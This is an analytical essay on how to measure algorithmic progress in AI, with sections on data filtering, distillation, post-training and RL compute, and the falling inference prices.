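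On ten benchmarks, training on the targeted data needed 4.7 times less compute than training on the lightly cleaned pool it came from, and 1.8 times less than training on the same pool filtered with the older DCLM-Baseline filter. Dividing the two suggests that the older filter reduced compute by a factor of about 2.6. On a second pool, the same division gives 1.9.

The gains behind these averages varied widely between tests. On the second pool, the gain over unfiltered data was 10.4-fold for ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but only 1.8-fold for WinoGrande. On 39 other tasks that the selection had not targeted, models trained on the targeted data scored 44.2, compared with 46.3 for those trained on DCLM-Baseline. An analyst using the first ten benchmarks would therefore conclude that data efficiency had nearly doubled, while one using the other 39 would see a small decline.

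The models had learned more about the subjects those ten benchmarks cover and less about other things. They had not simply memorised the answers, since removing pages that overlapped with the test questions hardly changed the scores. Selecting data for the 39 tasks instead avoided most of the trade-off. Models trained on that data scored 46.4 on the 39 tasks and still slightly beat those trained on DCLM-Baseline on the original ten.

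Other recent filters have gains of similar size. In *Predictive Data Selection* (2025), models trained on data from the DCLM filter needed three times as many tokens to match models trained on data from a new method. *Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) reports average gains of 1.27 to 2.42 over several baselines. Multiplying such factors into a long-run trend would be a mistake, because each new filter replaces the previous one and each team chose its own tests.

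### Millidge's argument

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that forecasters should divide AI progress into compute, algorithms and data, and that data accounts for a large part of the progress they now call algorithmic. He writes from experience in the field and says he offers no very detailed evidence.

His best example compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's Llama 2. He says the two have practically identical architectures and training methods, yet Qwen3 performs far better. He attributes almost all of the difference to Qwen3's training data, which is larger and much closer to what benchmarks measure, with large amounts of model-written mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, and may well do better on questions that benchmarks don't include, such as what obscure forum posts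 from 2008 said.

Only part of Qwen3's lead belongs in the residual, because its larger dataset took more compute to train on, and the usual accounts already subtract compute. Millidge also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data to AI developers, each had revenue of around $1 billion. This spending shows that developers think better data is worth paying for, but not how much compute it saves them.

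In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho largely accepts the argument and attributes most software progress to better data. He thinks this is a better explanation than scale-dependent algorithms for why models had kept improving over the previous year with little growth in training compute. But he isn't convinced that better data can account for the measured rate of progress, because some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very rapid progress.

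Millidge proposed training a 2022 model design and a 2025 one on data from each of those years, with the same compute, to settle whether better data or better design contributed more to progress. He would bet heavily on the data.

### Crossing model recipes with datasets

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and his co-author Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published model recipe and one public dataset. A recipe includes the architecture, the parameters' starting values, the rule for adjusting them and the learning-rate schedule. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, a fully open model. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, drawn from a much larger crawl with more sophisticated filtering.

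Patel and Han trained models with different combinations of recipes and datasets at five compute budgets from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes to find the best split between parameters and training tokens. Every model used the same tokenizer and processed at most 2,048 tokens at a time. They compared the models on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy English benchmarks, most of them multiple choice.

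The efficiency gain is the reference's compute budget divided by the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or dataset reached the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold gain between 2019 and 2025, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain.

Patel and Han report 3.24 times more gain from data than from recipes, dividing the data factor of 12.0 by the recipe factor of 3.7. Since efficiency gains multiply, their logarithms are a better basis for shares. The natural logarithms are 2.48 for data and 1.31 for recipes, so data accounts for about 66 per cent of the combined log gain. Seven months earlier, Byrnes guessed factors of 8 for data and 5 for learning algorithms for GPT-2 and nanochat, which would give data 56 per cent.

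### Twelve times 3.7 is not fifteen

If the gains were fully independent, the 2025 recipe on the 2025 dataset would be about 44 times as efficient as the 2019 recipe on the 2019 dataset. Patel and Han measured this combined gain at 1.57 times a year, or only about 15-fold over six years. Their error range of 1.49 to 1.65 times a year gives a six-year gain of between 11-fold and 20-fold. They mention that the joint figure is not a product of the separate ones, but do not explain why it is so much lower.

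They nevertheless call the two kinds of improvement mostly independent, because a recipe effect plus a dataset effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP.

The two findings are compatible, because one concerns scores and the other concerns compute. Suppose the old recipe and dataset score 30 with 10^17 FLOP, 38 with 10^18 and 42 with 10^19. A better dataset adds 4 points at every budget, and so does a better recipe. Either one alone reaches 42 with 10^18 FLOP, which is a tenfold gain. Together they add 8 points, so they reach 42 at the budget where the old pair would score 34, about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. The combined gain is therefore about 32-fold, less than the 100-fold found by multiplying the two separate gains.

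There are other possible reasons. Some improvements may help less in small runs, and with a 15-fold gain the newest pair needs about 7 × 10^17 FLOP to match the reference. Patel and Han also trained each combination in the grid only once, and the remaining 12 per cent of the variation could include an overlap between the newest recipe and the newest data.

The share credited to data depends on the order in which we add the improvements. In the table, we assume that Patel and Han measured each separate gain from the 2019 pair.

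| How to divide the gain | Factor for data | Factor for recipes | Data's share of log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate gains, 44× in total | 12.0 | 3.7 | 66% |
| Joint gain of 15×, data first | 12.0 | 1.2 | 92% |
| Joint gain of 15×, recipe first | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |
| Joint gain of 15×, average of both orders | 7.0 | 2.1 | 72% |

Data comes out ahead in every row, but only barely in one of them.

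Some data has value only with a particular training method. A commenter on Byrnes's post pointed out that certain training problems would have been useless before researchers invented the kind of reinforcement learning that uses them. If neither the method nor the data achieves anything alone, whichever is added second gets all the credit, and averaging over both orders gives each half. Filtered web text is easier to assess because any of the seven recipes can use it. So the independence Patel and Han found may not extend to newer forms of training.

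### Small models and large ones

Patel and Han acknowledge that their largest budget is tiny by current standards and that a test of coding or difficult problem-solving might favour different data. The Pile, a collection from 22 sources including patents, legal opinions and scientific papers, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on their tests. They suggest that such text doesn't help much with easy multiple-choice questions in English. One of the recipes, GPT-NeoX, also did worse than GPT-2 at the largest budget, and Patel and Han had to extrapolate efficiency figures for both NeoX and the Pile.

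They also warn against concluding that model research mattered little. They think its main contribution was making larger training runs possible. As models and clusters grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and much research has gone into preventing this. Runs of 10^19 FLOP seldom encounter these problems, so the experiment could not measure the benefit. The argument is plausible, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

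The design also leaves out the two largest gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. GPT-2 is already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs happened before the comparison begins. Because Patel and Han optimized model size in every case, even the GPT-2 recipe uses a split of compute between model size and training data that developers did not widely adopt until 2022. At larger budgets, including that change in the comparison would alone have increased the gain from recipes.

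Filtering, by contrast, probably helps large models less. The Apple team found that models did best with the top 3 per cent of documents at 10^20 FLOP but the top 30 per cent at 10^23. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) found a similar pattern for models trained on images with captions. A strict filter leaves less text, so a model with a large compute budget has to be trained on the same text many times. Frontier developers also train on far more text per parameter than the compute-optimal amount, so they run short of filtered text sooner.

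Mohri and colleagues trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest models did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. With enough training, however, models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample. Even adding documents with their words in random order helped the 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because the model can still learn which words tend to appear together.

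With larger samples, unfiltered text needs much more compute to outperform filtered text. For the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that it would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately strict filter, near 10^30 FLOP. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times less. Their largest sample had 10 billion tokens, so the projection extrapolates 24,000-fold and could easily be far off. Still, it suggests that filtering helps at the amounts of compute used today, even if it saves a smaller share of compute than it did in Patel and Han's runs.

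Data progress includes larger datasets as well as better filtering. At the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, and OpenWebText has about 9 billion. A run of 10^22 FLOP needs about 180 billion, so it would have to go through OpenWebText 20 times. The advantage of a larger modern dataset would therefore grow with compute.

Adding missing subjects may have the same effect. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studies models whose developers filtered one subject out of the training data. These models' loss on that subject fell more slowly with compute than the loss of ordinary models, so restoring the data would save more compute in larger runs. This makes it hard to say whether 12.0 is too high or too low for a frontier model, while the factor of 3.7 is more likely to be too low.

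### The teacher's compute

Patel and Han did not study synthetic data (text written by a model) or distillation (training a small "student" model on a stronger teacher's outputs). These may well be the most powerful ways to improve data, and are also the most likely to distort estimates of algorithmic progress, because the usual count leaves out the teacher's compute.

DistilBERT is a small model distilled from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. That reduction in compute is an apparent efficiency gain of about 33 times.

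That figure is too high even for the student alone, because the two models do not perform equally well. The student should be compared with an ordinary model that reaches 97 per cent of BERT's performance. Extra compute brings diminishing returns, so such a model might need much less compute than BERT did.

The larger problem is that the comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training BERT takes 100 units of compute and training DistilBERT from it takes 3, someone who starts with neither needs 103 units to get the student, slightly more than BERT alone takes. The compute per student falls if many students share one teacher. With ten students it is 13 units each, an apparent gain of 7.7 times over training BERT. With a hundred it is 4 units each, a gain of 25 times. Only a developer who doesn't have to train the teacher saves the full 97 units.

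Synthetic data creates the same problem less visibly. Nemotron-CC, the second pool in the Apple team's experiments, contains 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion come from web pages that a model rephrased. Without further filtering, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 60.8 on MMLU after training on this pool and 54.6 after training on the other. The pools also differ in other ways, so we cannot attribute the whole difference to rephrasing.

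Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 10 billion parameters would need about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to write 1.9 trillion tokens, not including the compute for reading the original pages. Training each of the 7-billion-parameter models took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The unrecorded compute for writing the text would be about two-thirds of the recorded training compute, though developers can reuse the text for many models.

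Fixed-score estimates are especially prone to this error. The first model to reach a score cannot have learned from a stronger one, but every later model on the line might have. The uncounted compute is therefore concentrated at the later end of the line, which makes the line steeper. The result is a reasonable measure of catch-up progress but not of frontier progress, because only a follower with access to a good teacher model can match the leader with as little compute as the line shows.

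According to Epoch AI, if the best existing model took 10^25 FLOP to train, distillation lets others match it with less compute, but doesn't let anyone surpass it with another 10^25 FLOP. There may be exceptions at the frontier. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI distilled its reasoning model o3 partly from GPT-4.5.

Byrnes argues that distillation can keep raising efficiency after developers first adopt it. A commenter on his post thought the gain would come only once, since large and small models would afterwards improve at the same pace. Byrnes replied that a student of fixed size gets better when its teacher does. A developer with a newer teacher can therefore match last year's student with a smaller model. If the teacher improved because its developer spent more compute on it, the growth of compute at the frontier shows up as greater efficiency in the student.

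## Post-training methods and the compute they use

Post-training, like distillation, can make a model look more efficient than it is, because analysts' best compute estimates are for pretraining, the stage before it.

Pretraining, the main text-prediction stage, produces a model that continues text. If a user asks it a question, it may well respond with more questions. Developers correct this with instruction tuning, which trains the model on examples of people following instructions and often also rewards it for answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning (RL) on checkable tasks, the model attempts a maths or programming problem many times, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This kind of training produces most reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning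 model, o1, in 2024.

OpenAI probably built o1 from GPT-4o, and o1 does far better at maths. An analyst who only has figures for pretraining compute sees no growth in compute between the two models and assigns the whole improvement to the residual. Part of the improvement does come from a better method, but OpenAI also spent extra compute on the RL stage, and o1 uses more compute each time it answers.

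### Taking apart a tenfold gain

In a hypothetical example, a developer pretrains a model with 10^25 FLOP and does almost no post-training. The model writes 1,000 tokens per answer. The developer then uses 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train the same model with RL, after which it writes 10,000 tokens per answer. It now scores as well as a model pretrained the old way with 10^26 FLOP and given almost no post-training. An analyst who counts only pretraining reports a tenfold efficiency gain.

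Counting the RL stage raises the training compute to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and lowers the gain to 8.3. To account for the longer answers, we need to convert inference compute (the compute a model uses to answer) into equivalent training compute. Toby Ord's *How well does RL scale?* cites two estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute improves a model about as much as 100 times as much training compute. If that ratio holds at every scale, multiplying inference compute by x is equivalent to multiplying training compute by x^(2/3). Using ten times as many tokens is then equivalent to using 4.6 times the training compute, which leaves a gain of 1.8.

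| Compute counted | RL uses 20% as much as pretraining | RL uses as much as pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 10 | 10 |
| All training | 8.3 | 5 |
| All training and longer answers | 1.8 | 1.1 |

The bottom row probably understates the new method's contribution. The old model might have gained little from writing ten times as much, because nobody had trained it to use the extra tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, agrees with him that RL works in large part by letting models make productive use of longer outputs. If the method and the extra tokens each add little without the other, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

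### Techniques before reasoning models

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used only published results to estimate efficiency gains for a range of earlier techniques. They looked for cases where a smaller model with one of these techniques did better than a larger model. For example, Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, did better than GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was at least 20-fold.

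Single techniques usually gave gains of 5 to 30 times, but a few were far outside that range:

| Technique | Efficiency gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20 on facts, maths and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Asking the model to think step by step | over 9 on many tests | none | 10× |
| A second model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 0.05% | 200× |
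| Fine-tuning on clean scientific text, then a majority vote | over 2,000 on two maths tests | 10% | over 64× |
| InstructGPT (instruction tuning) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | 1× |

The extra training used little compute in nearly every case, so counting it would hardly change these gains. Inference compute matters much more. By Ord's conversion rate, using 200 times more compute per answer is equivalent to using 34 times more training compute, which is enough to account for the whole measured gain from choosing among 100 answers.

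InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 mostly reflects how poor a substitute pretraining is for instruction tuning. Scaling up a model that only continues text does little to make it follow instructions, so the old method would need an enormous amount of compute to catch up. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes goes further and puts instruction tuning with human preferences, RL on checkable tasks and reasoning in a category of changes that aren't really quantifiable as efficiency. That seems reasonable for abilities that scale barely affects, but too strong for tests on which larger models also improve, since we can at least ask how much larger a model would have to be to match the gain.

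*Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes a footnote in Anthropic's safety policy that gives an informal, unexplained estimate of 3 times a year for post-training improvements. Anthropic multiplies this by 4.2 for growth in compute and 2.8 for algorithms, for a total of about 35 times a year. The 2.8 matches Ho and colleagues' rate for pretraining, so the total avoids much of the double counting that would result from using a trend in benchmark scores instead.

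From 2018 to 2024, a factor of 3 a year compounds to about 730-fold. Three techniques with ninefold gains would produce the same total if their gains multiplied fully. Davidson and colleagues found several techniques with gains of about ninefold, but on different tests, and they did not know how large the combined gain would be.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required new tests of a model after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic measured those improvements in months because it did not yet have a metric for them. The July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), illustrates a year of progress with 3 times more compute and 3 times better algorithms, and has no separate factor for post-training. Those numbers are only an example, so we can't infer from them whether Anthropic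 has changed its estimate.

### The gain from the first reasoning models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made the best-known estimate for reasoning models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores and training compute of OpenAI's GPT models. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart, then divided that by the compute actually used to train it.

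On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, o1 at its most thorough setting showed a gain of about 9 times over GPT-4o. Ho and Berg made similar comparisons on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other OpenAI models. They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming the newer model was the older one with some reasoning training. The gains for Claude ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central estimate of about 10.

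They think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20 per cent more training compute. The increase in inference was far larger. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet without its extended thinking mode, and turning that mode on multiplied its output by another 10 to 20, for a total of 20 to 60 times as many.

Because Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, Ho and Berg could estimate the effects of reasoning training and longer thinking separately. They found that the two contributed about equally, so a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each. But the half they attribute to training also includes some extra inference, because the model writes 2 to 3 times as much even with extended thinking off.

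At Ord's exchange rate, the full 60-fold increase in tokens would be worth 15 times more training. That is more than the whole gain, so it would mean that reasoning training had made the model worse. More likely, the rate overstates the value of extra tokens for these models. The factor of 3.2 is therefore a better guide than the 1.8 in the hypothetical example, although it comes from one pair of models.

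One error instead lowers the estimated gain from reasoning. OpenAI's methods improved as it scaled up the GPT series, so the fitted curve includes some of the gains from better methods in the effect of compute, as in Merali's experiment.

The choice of tests probably matters more. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined showed almost no improvement from reasoning. Tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photograph was taken had some of the smallest gains. Scores on most of the other benchmarks rose by more than 5 percentage points, but benchmarks tend to consist of questions with checkable answers, which are also the easiest to use for RL. A tenfold gain on maths and science questions may correspond to a much smaller gain on work that is difficult to grade.

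Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses the estimate to explain how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding, even though it was probably trained with less compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older post-training. Training costs fall by a factor of 9.2, but the comparison leaves out the cost of longer answers.

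### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Better RL methods should also reduce the compute that the RL stage itself needs. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this with more than 400,000 hours of GPU time. They trained models on maths problems and fitted the share of held-out problems they solved, R, to the compute spent on RL, C:

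R − R₀ = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems the model solves before RL, and A is the ceiling that share approaches with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For stable methods, curves fitted to the first half of a run predicted the second half well, including in one run of 100,000 GPU-hours.

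A higher B saves different amounts of compute at different points on the curve. B was 2.01 for ScaleRL, the combined recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, and 1.77 when they switched back to an older rule for turning rewards into updates. If both curves had the same ceiling and midpoint, the newer rule would do slightly worse below the midpoint and save nothing at it. It would save 14 per cent of the compute needed to reach nine-tenths of the possible gain, and more beyond that. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods that look better at small compute budgets fall behind at large ones.

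Other changes affect the ceiling, A. Using more precise numbers for the calculations in the model's final layer raised A from 0.52 to 0.61, well outside the error margin of 0.02. No amount of compute would get the old method above 0.52, so the efficiency gain for any higher target has no finite value. Yet removing the same fix from the complete recipe made little difference to a model with 8 billion parameters. As in the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, a component's contribution depends on what else is in the design.

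These results weaken Ord's pessimistic estimate, calculated from OpenAI's charts, that RL compute would have to grow 10,000-fold to match the benefit of 100 times more inference. Epoch AI replies that the data are limited and that ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as that of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1. Since the compute axis is logarithmic, a curve twice as steep would reduce the required increase from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. Khatri and colleagues used much less compute than OpenAI did for o1, so this shows only how sensitive the estimate is to the slope. Epoch AI also thinks RL has probably become considerably more efficient since o1, in large part through better and more varied training tasks, which would count as data progress under the definitions used for pretraining.

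The benefit of RL also depends on the model it starts from. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best performance with a sixth as much RL compute. An analyst who recorded only RL compute would see a sixfold efficiency gain, although the method was the same.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how the benefit of RL depends on pretraining. They used chess, where they could control the training data. They pretrained models on human games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Each tenfold increase in RL compute improved the results by a roughly fixed amount, and that amount grew with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed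 the same pattern. RL is therefore a scale-dependent improvement in these experiments, and its growing benefit as developers pretrain on more data can look like progress in post-training methods.

How much RL appears to help also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Shen and colleagues found that it consistently raised the share of puzzles a model solved on its first try. When they counted a puzzle as solved if any of 16 tries succeeded, the larger models hardly improved and sometimes got slightly worse, so much of their gain from RL was in needing fewer attempts.

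### How much compute post-training takes

According to Epoch AI, until late 2024 developers typically used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. DeepSeek then used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for its R1-Zero model, which was 3.75 per cent of the model's pretraining compute, according to Khatri and colleagues. They report that RL compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

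RL can use a lot of compute because the model learns little from each attempt. Ord explains in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, that a model in pretraining learns something from every token. In RL on checkable tasks, it may have to write thousands or even millions of tokens before it learns whether its answer was right, which is a single bit of information.

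Epoch AI cites an estimate that post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such growth could not continue for much more than a year.

The evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that the coding-tool company Cursor used more compute on RL for its Composer 1.5 model than on pretraining the base model. The article concludes that the same is now true at frontier laboratories, but a second-hand report about one specialised coding model is weak evidence for that.

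Shen and colleagues found that the best share of compute for RL in their 20-million-parameter chess model rose from 5 to 32 per cent as the total budget grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical setting in which pretraining always gets the largest share, and the best share for RL first rises and then falls. Both results concern what developers should do with tiny models, so they don't show how much compute the large companies use for RL.

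Even a published total would be hard to interpret without a breakdown. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides RL compute into generating attempts, updating the model and running any other model that grades the answers, and recommends that researchers report this split as well as the total. The usual approximation of 6 × parameters × tokens covers only the updates. Generating the attempts adds about 2 operations per parameter per token, including tokens from attempts that the developer discards.

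The final training run also uses a small part of the compute that goes into developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and other research.

We can put a rough limit on how far missing RL compute has distorted the trend. If post-training rose from 1 per cent to 100 per cent of pretraining compute over two years, an analyst who ignored it would underestimate the growth of training compute by a factor of about 2, or 1.4 a year. Correcting for this would reduce an apparent efficiency gain of 10 times a year to about 7, and one of 3 times a year to about 2. The distortion could become much larger if RL compute keeps growing beyond pretraining compute.

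### What the published rates include

Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time excludes post-training. Scher's estimates and those in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* include some of the gains from post-training because they use benchmark scores of finished models. So does the estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) of a threefold efficiency gain per year, with an interval from 2 to 40. Epoch AI describes these estimates as mostly about pretraining, because so little data on post-training compute is public.

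To isolate a yearly rate for post-training, an analyst would need scores for many models before and after that stage, and the compute each model used for it. Developers rarely publish either. The before-and-after comparisons by Davidson and colleagues and by Ho and Berg measure single steps, which don't give a yearly rate.

A one-time gain can still steepen a trend. Scher's line for a score of 5 runs from March 2023 to August 2025 and falls 16-fold a year. If the models at its end reason and those at its start do not, a one-time tenfold gain from reasoning would account for a factor of about 2.6 a year, leaving a factor of about 6. In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the commenter who had challenged Scher's method listed reasoning training as one reason the result was too high. Scher asked why this was a problem. He has a point if the rate covers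 only training compute, because reasoning is a real improvement that followers can adopt. The objection is stronger if the rate is meant to cover the total cost of a capability, or if a forecaster expects a gain of that size to recur every few years.

The overall pace of progress shows signs of such a step. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score on its index of capabilities rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. This change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, although o1 appeared five months later. The length of the tasks that models can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR, grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024, which fits the timing of reasoning models better. But developers adopted the new methods, spent more on RL and let models write longer answers at about the same time,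 so neither trend can separate the effects of these three changes.

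## Inference efficiency and the price of a fixed capability

Running a model of any given ability has become far cheaper, even though reasoning models write much longer answers than their predecessors. In November 2021, OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens for GPT-3, which scores 44 per cent on MMLU. By September 2024, according to Epoch AI's price data, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B scored 64 per cent and cost $0.08 per million tokens, a 750-fold fall in price in under three years.

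Inference efficiency concerns how much money or computation it takes to run a model at a given level of performance. METR (2026) describes one measure, the lowest spending at which a model reaches a chosen score. This measure has no finite value for a model that can't reach the score at any price, so it tracks catch-up progress, as the fixed-score estimates of training compute do.

Analysts use three units:

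- Price per token is what a provider charges for each token a model reads or writes.
- Price per task also takes into account how many tokens the model needs to finish the task.
- Operations per answer, roughly 2 × active parameters × tokens, measure computation and do not depend on prices.

Suppose an old model with 100 billion parameters answers a question in 1,000 tokens at $10 per million. A new one with 10 billion parameters answers it equally well but needs 5,000 tokens at $2 per million. The price per token has fallen fivefold and the operations per answer have halved, but the answer still costs one cent.

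### Dividing out hardware and margins

A provider's price can fall because chips get cheaper, because competition cuts into its profit margin, or because the model and the programs that run it need less hardware for the same work. As yearly factors:

fall in price = cheaper hardware × lower margins × better software

Prices are public, and analysts can estimate the cost of hardware. Margins are harder to estimate because providers rarely disclose them. The software factor is a residual, like the efficiency trend in training. Nobody observes it, so analysts divide the fall in price by the changes in hardware cost and margins and call the remainder algorithmic progress.

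The most careful attempt so far is by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They recovered old token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and always took the cheapest provider. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's benchmark tests, which gives the cost of running the whole benchmark. For GPQA Diamond, the set of science questions, they had 138 prices for 93 models. They then fitted:

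ln(price) = constant + b × ln(y/(1 − y)) + c × years

Here y is the benchmark score, and the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(−c) a year. The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier model.

To remove the effect of margins, they repeated the fit with open-weight models only. Anyone with suitable hardware can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. To remove the effect of hardware, they multiplied the result by 0.7, on the basis that the cost of a given amount of chip performance falls by 30 per cent a year.

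| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | OTIS Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, all models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Fall in price, open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Lower margins (first row ÷ second row) | 1.15 | 2.5 |
| Cheaper hardware (1 ÷ 0.7) | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Left for software | 3.2 | 3.3 |

On a logarithmic scale, software accounts for about 70 per cent of the fall in price on the science questions and 48 per cent on the competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues also tested SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and found that the price fell by a factor of 4.7 a year. With only 13 prices, that estimate is compatible with anything from a rise in price to a 32-fold fall.

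The hardware figure may contain a small slip. The cited Epoch AI page is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. If a dollar buys 30 per cent more, the cost falls by only 23 per cent, and the software factor for GPQA Diamond is 3.5 instead of 3.2. A newer Epoch AI estimate puts growth in performance per dollar at 49 per cent a year since 2023, which reduces the software factor to 3.1. However, growth was only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. If providers' hardware costs had halved each year in line with new chips, the software factor would be 2.3. Providers also run models on chips they bought earlier, so the right figure is probably higher.

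The margin adjustment depends on an assumption that is harder to check. If companies that host open-weight models also cut their margins during these 20 months, the software factor still includes those cuts. Developers of closed models may also have found more ways to save computation, in which case the gap between open and closed models isn't purely commercial.

The choice of models matters more than either adjustment. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just those with the best combination of score and price, the price of a fixed GPQA score fell by only 1.2 times a year. After the hardware adjustment, that leaves a factor of 0.85, which would mean software got worse. They reply that many developers optimise for speed or for other abilities, which is reasonable, but it means the factor of 3 describes the best models for these benchmarks and not the typical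 model. Even for the best models, the 90 per cent interval on GPQA Diamond is 1.5 to 6.8.

### Where the savings come from

The largest source of savings is probably smaller models. Llama 3.2 3B has about 3 billion parameters and GPT-3 has 175 billion, so Llama needs nearly 60 times fewer operations per token. The price fell 750-fold, which leaves a factor of about 13 for cheaper chips, thinner margins and everything else. Epoch AI attributes the reduction in model size to better training, including distillation.

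Mixture-of-experts models also need fewer operations per token. Gundlach and colleagues found that, among open-weight models, mixture-of-experts models offered the best value at moderate and high levels of spending, while dense models were cheapest for the lowest scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because the mixture-of-experts models were often newer and may also have been trained on better data.

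Providers can also use quantization, which stores each of a model's parameters with fewer bits. The model then needs less memory, and many chips can process the shorter numbers faster. These savings are hard to assign to hardware or software. Epoch AI measures a chip's performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per operation, so a chip that runs twice as fast at half the precision shows no improvement. The saving therefore counts toward the software factor, even though it needs a chip designed for low precision. The saving is also limited, because rounding too coarsely damages the model. The investment firm a16z cited quantization as one area where further rapid progress was uncertain.

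Batching and caching make inference more efficient without changing the model. A chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory, and batching many users' requests together lets one fetch serve all of them. Caching stores the results of processing text so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. This matters most for agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and reread much of the same material at each step.

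*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) reports that when the model Kimi K3 did programming tasks at low thinking effort, cached input made up 90 per cent of the tokens but only 27 per cent of the cost at list prices. The figures imply that a cached token costs a tenth as much as fresh input. Without the discount, the same work would have cost about 3.4 times as much. An analyst who recorded only the standard price per token would miss this saving.

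### Training longer to run cheaper

A developer can also make inference more efficient by using more compute in training. The Chinchilla rule gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but doesn't account for the cost of running it. A smaller model can reach the same performance if the developer trains it on far more text than the rule recommends, which raises the cost of training but lowers the cost of each answer.

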